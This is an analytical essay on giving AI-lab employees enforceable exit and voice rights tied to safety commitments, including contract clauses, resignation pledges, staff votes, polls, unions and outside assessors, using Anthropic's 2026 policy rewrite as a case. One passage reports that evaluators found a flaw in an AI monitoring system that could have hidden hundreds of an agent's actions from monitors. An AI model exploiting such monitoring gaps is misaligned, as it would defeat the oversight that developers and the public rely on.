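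Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep automating its research. According to thezvi, its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using each version of Claude to help build the next, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Staff who expect the plan to succeed have a reason to bargain now for rights that will still bind the company when it no longer needs their work.

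## How could exit and voice be tied to a developer's commitments?

Staff who want rights that will outlast their bargaining power need them written into a contract, a company charter or an agreement with an outsider. Each right needs a triggering event, someone to decide whether it has occurred, and a consequence the company can't easily cancel. The triggering event is harder to define than it looks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its safety framework without breaking any rule, so a right triggered only by a broken promise would not have helped its staff.

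### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Before 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the policy's most significant update yet. Under the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads its competitors, and the delay lasts only while it believes the lead is significant. In the second, all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

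In a post on the change, Anthropic (2026) explained why the old approach had disappointed it:

- Its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
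- One company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that nobody can currently secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. These are serious reasons. Anthropic could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent. However, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost, and competition makes a promise to pause harder to keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post on thezvi, argues that Anthropic gave up hard commitments in favour of arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

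Staff have no formal say in changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Employees can anonymously report "noncompliance", but that doesn't cover a change the board has properly approved.

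### Wording that would have caught it

Suppose an Anthropic researcher's contract had let her resign with severance if the company materially breached its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's rewrite of that policy would have given her no claim. Anthropic says it made the change before its models reached the higher danger levels, so it had not yet had to keep the promise it removed. From 24 February, its conduct would have been judged against the new text.

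A clause that covered the rewrite might read as follows (the wording is only an illustration):

> This clause applies if the company trains or releases a model without the safeguards that its policy required on the date of this agreement. It also applies if the company removes, suspends or makes conditional any commitment in that version of the policy to delay training or release, whether or not the board approved the change.

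The first sentence specifies which version of the policy counts. The second would have applied on 24 February, because Anthropic replaced a general promise to delay with one that covers two situations. The contract would also have to name an outside arbitrator, since the policy leaves it to the Responsible Scaling Officer to interpret its terms.

Tying a clause to a fixed version of a developer's commitments has a drawback, because some relaxations are sensible. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritise frequent testing. A clause that applied to every change would be worse still, because revisions can be frequent and can tighten some commitments while weakening others. Anthropic lists further versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 2 April, 29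 April and 26 May 2026, and another followed in July. The July version lets the Trust demand an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, its regular assessments of how dangerous its models are, but it also weakens staff access to them. In February the company promised unredacted reports to staff with regular clearance, whereas in July it promised them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest. A usable clause would therefore list the few commitments that staff care about most.

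The main designs for tying exit and voice to such commitments are at very different stages:

| Design | What it mainly changes | Would it have covered the rewrite? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation for good reason | Raises E | Only with wording like that above | Exists only elsewhere |
| Early vesting | Raises E, can lower c | Only with wording like that above | Exists only elsewhere |
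| Joint pledge to resign | Raises L | Yes, if signatories chose that red line | Untried |
| Notice period or staff vote | Raises L, or gives staff a veto | Yes | Untried for safety frameworks |
| Staff-elected director | Adds a vote and information | Yes, but the others could outvote her | Exists only elsewhere |
| Anonymous poll for the board | Lowers c | Only if staff heard of the plan first | Exists only elsewhere |
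| Safety staff union | Lowers c, raises L | Probably not | Staff are attempting one at Google DeepMind |
| Outside assessors | Lowers c, adds a penalty | Only by publicising it afterwards | Exists at Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Paying people who leave

Many American executives can resign "for good reason" and collect the severance they would get if the company fired them. Good reasons usually include a large pay cut, a demotion or a forced move to another city. Under a standard version that US tax rules recognise, the executive has up to 90 days to object, and the employer then has at least 30 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, she can resign and collect the severance. No leading AI developer has announced a similar provision for breaches of its safety framework.

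Such a clause could turn two of the failures in the exit-voice game into successes. Suppose cutting the six weeks of testing breaches the framework, and severance is worth 0.5 to the researcher and costs the company 0.5. In the case where she kept silent, severance raises her exit value from −0.2 to 0.3. She would now leave if management ignored her, so management gives way because it needs her. In the case where the company could spare her, severance lowers the value to the company of letting her go from 1 to 0.5. Giving way is worth 0.6, so the company gives way there too.

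Besides protecting the company, the period for putting things right means the researcher has to object before she can be paid, so the company hears her objection while it can still restore the tests. If she could collect a very large severance without objecting first, she might prefer leaving quietly to winning the argument.

Early vesting works in a similar way. Start-ups often promise founders and executives that their unvested shares will vest at once if someone buys the company. A single-trigger clause requires only the sale, while a double-trigger clause also requires that the person then lose their job or resign for good reason. In a safety clause, a breach of the developer's safety commitments would replace the sale as the trigger. A single trigger would let a dissenter stay and argue without risking her unvested shares, but the company would have to vest everyone's shares early, including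 those of staff who didn't mind the breach. A double trigger would cost the company less and mainly help people who leave.

A company could evade either kind of clause by denying the breach, hiding the evidence or writing a framework too vague to break. It could also leave the clause out of new contracts, so that it covers fewer people as existing staff leave.

### A worked early-vesting clause

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 employees, each with $480,000 of equity due to vest over the next year. If an arbitrator finds a serious breach and the company doesn't fix it within 30 days, anyone who resigns in the following 60 days keeps that equity. Replacing each person who leaves costs the company $500,000 in recruitment and lost work, and skipping six weeks of tests saves it $100 million.

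| | 5% leave | 30% leave |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who leave | 50 | 300 |
| Equity they keep | $24 million | $144 million |
| Cost of replacing them | $25 million | $150 million |
| Total cost to the company | $49 million | $294 million |
| Saved by skipping the tests | $100 million | $100 million |

The equity is a real cost to the company, which would otherwise have taken those shares back and could have offered them to replacements. If 5% of employees would leave, the company still gains $51 million by breaking its promise, but if 30% would leave, it loses $194 million. It breaks even at about 102 departures, compared with 200 if the contracts had no such clause. With a single trigger, the company would owe all 1,000 employees a total of $480 million even if nobody left.

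The sums at a real developer could be much larger. Anthropic had $23.7 billion of expense still to record on its restricted stock units in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK, or about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed that September. If 5% of them left and each kept that much, they would take about $1.2 billion. That is only about 0.1% of what Anthropic was worth at its offer price, and existing shareholders would bear it as a slight dilution. Losing 265 people would probably be a more serious threat to a company that size than losing the money.

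The clause also gives some staff a reason to claim a breach that didn't happen. Suppose an employee has already accepted a job at a rival. If a claim would cost her $10,000 in legal fees and bring her $480,000 if it succeeded, it is worth making whenever she puts her chances above about 2%. If she won, her new employer would benefit too, since it would not have to compensate her for the shares she left behind. Worse, a tester who noticed that the company was about to miss a required test might say nothing until the breach had happened.

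The contract could reduce these problems by paying only people who had reported the breach in time for the company to fix it, or who could not have known about it. Paying half the equity would raise the break-even chance to about 4%, which is still low. A precise definition of a breach would help more, because an arbitrator could dismiss a weak claim quickly. Under a double trigger, an employee who wants to stay has little reason to make a false claim, since she gets nothing unless she resigns.

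### A pledge to resign together

Employees could pledge to resign without the company's agreement, which a severance clause would need. Each would sign the same promise to leave if the company crossed a stated red line, and the promise would take effect only once enough colleagues had signed. People who work on AI safety have proposed versions of this, though no group of staff at a leading developer has announced one. OpenAI's staff jointly threatened to resign in November 2023, but only after the board had dismissed Sam Altman.

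The threshold deals with the fear of resigning alone. A neutral third party could hold the names. Callisto, an American non-profit, does something similar with reports of sexual assault, keeping them sealed until two people name the same perpetrator.

But when the red line is crossed, each signatory may still prefer to stay, and a court is very unlikely to order anyone to resign. Each signatory could make the pledge more credible by leaving a deposit that goes to charity if they break it. An engineer with an exit value of −0.2 would then leave if breaking the pledge cost her 0.3. Staff on visas might be unable to take part.

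The third party should also keep the number of signatures private until it passes the threshold, because if management learned that only twelve of 1,000 employees had signed, it could safely ignore them. Management could respond by offering retention bonuses or by stopping just short of the red line. Staff would also find it hard to word the red line. A mild one won't persuade many people to give up their equity, and the company might not cross a drastic one until it was too late to matter.

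A big advantage of the pledge over a contract is that staff choose the red line themselves, so they can include a rewrite of the commitments even if the company's own rules allow it. They could also pledge to resign over a pause, and a neutral third party would have no reason to refuse their signatures.

### Giving staff a say before a change

Anthropic could have told its staff about the February rewrite 30 days before it took effect. Notice would give them time to find out who else objected and to organise, though it wouldn't give them a vote. Similarly, US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to the main ones. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer publish a changed framework up to 30 days after the change.

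A binding vote would go further, because staff could block a change without threatening to leave. The company might hold a vote only if 5% of employees asked for one, to avoid a ballot over every correction. Staff should be able to vote to stop a commitment from being weakened but not to remove one, since those who dislike a commitment to pause might otherwise vote to remove it.

Companies could avoid an employee vote on withdrawing commitments by moving their promises into a document the vote doesn't cover. Anthropic already keeps many of its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not hard commitments. It says only that it will "strive" not to lower those goals when it can't meet them. A vote might also discourage promises, because executives may decide not to make a commitment if they know they will need their employees' permission to withdraw it.

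A vote might not have saved the pause promise either, because Anthropic's staff might have accepted the argument that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. But the board would have had to persuade them first.

A staff-elected director could object while executives were still drafting the change. Worker directors elsewhere have had little effect when they hold a minority of seats, so the voting rule would matter more than the seat. If one of Anthropic's seven directors represented staff, the other six could outvote her. But if weakening a listed commitment required six votes, she and one other director could block it.

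The founders could later use their majority of the general votes to help remove that rule from the charter, unless the charter also required the employees' consent. Anthropic could use its Class E shares for this, since they already give employees votes on a few matters. It would have to extend those votes to changes in the safety framework, and preferably give each employee one vote instead of linking votes to charitable pledges.

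### Polls and a safety union

Speaking up is least risky when everyone answers the same question anonymously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has surveyed its staff about safety culture for decades, but no leading AI developer has promised regular safety polls whose results go straight to the board.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report on a highly capable model is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The executives, the board or the Trust decide whether that is so, and the policy notes that employees who have read the full report can raise concerns. At present, one of them has to come forward. Anthropic could instead poll all 200 or more readers on whether the public version leaves out something important, and the board would learn how many thought it did.

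*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests another good question for technical staff, which is whether they expect current methods of controlling models to remain reliable in three, six and twelve months. The paper proposes that outsiders ask this in interviews, but the question would also suit a poll. Asking it repeatedly would show directors whether staff confidence was falling.

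Management can weaken a poll by choosing bland questions, and nobody on a team of four is really anonymous. An internal audit team could run the poll instead. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers should have an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, and that whistleblowers could also use it. He warns that such a team slows work down and that executives can capture it. The board can also ignore alarming poll results unless outsiders see them too.

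A union could protect individual dissenters by negotiating a contract that allows dismissal only for just cause and has an arbitrator settle disputes. A union of only safety staff would have little leverage from threatening to strike, and American employers can legally hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions.

A union may best influence safety by bargaining over pay. American employers can usually refuse to bargain over product decisions, but they must bargain over severance and vesting. A union could therefore demand the good-reason or early-vesting clause as part of a pay deal, so that breaking the safety framework would cost the company money. It could do this without claiming a right to run the company.

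### Talking to outside assessors

Developers have been quickest to adopt a design that lets independent assessors work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors interview staff, send them questionnaires, attend meetings and read internal messaging channels. They warn developers that employees may tell assessors about concerns they haven't raised with management. This makes the design attractive for staff who have nowhere else to take such concerns. An assessor who publishes the concerns also penalizes the company, as a regulator or a newspaper might. But employees may censor themselves when an assessor is present, or move their conversations elsewhere.

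Much depends on the terms of outside evaluators' access. Six METR employees now have desks, company laptops and internal access at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews, which would matter to an employee who disagrees with her manager. Anthropic's other assessors have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

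OpenAI has been more restrictive. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI had both accompanied on site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the researchers were not free to say if it had. The November agreements allow more disclosure, but thezvi points out that assessors have no access to Slack and that none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An employee who believes the company has broken its framework would have to find an assessor willing to go beyond the agreed scope.

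She would also have to trust that the conversation was safe. After OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. A written rule letting staff speak privately to any assessor on company premises, and barring the company from asking what they said, would make it much safer to speak up.

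Developers also choose their assessors and can decline to renew an agreement. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its assessment, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An assessor that could lose other work with the developer may be slower to publish a staff complaint.

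Charnock and colleagues want assessors to take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or to bodies such as Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and eventually to a government agency if the company fails to act. Staff could then reach, through the assessors, trustees who have no duty to answer them. Assessors could also supply evidence for an early-vesting claim, but they shouldn't decide it, because a company that could lose $144 million over a finding by an assessor such as METR would have a strong reason to show that assessor less.
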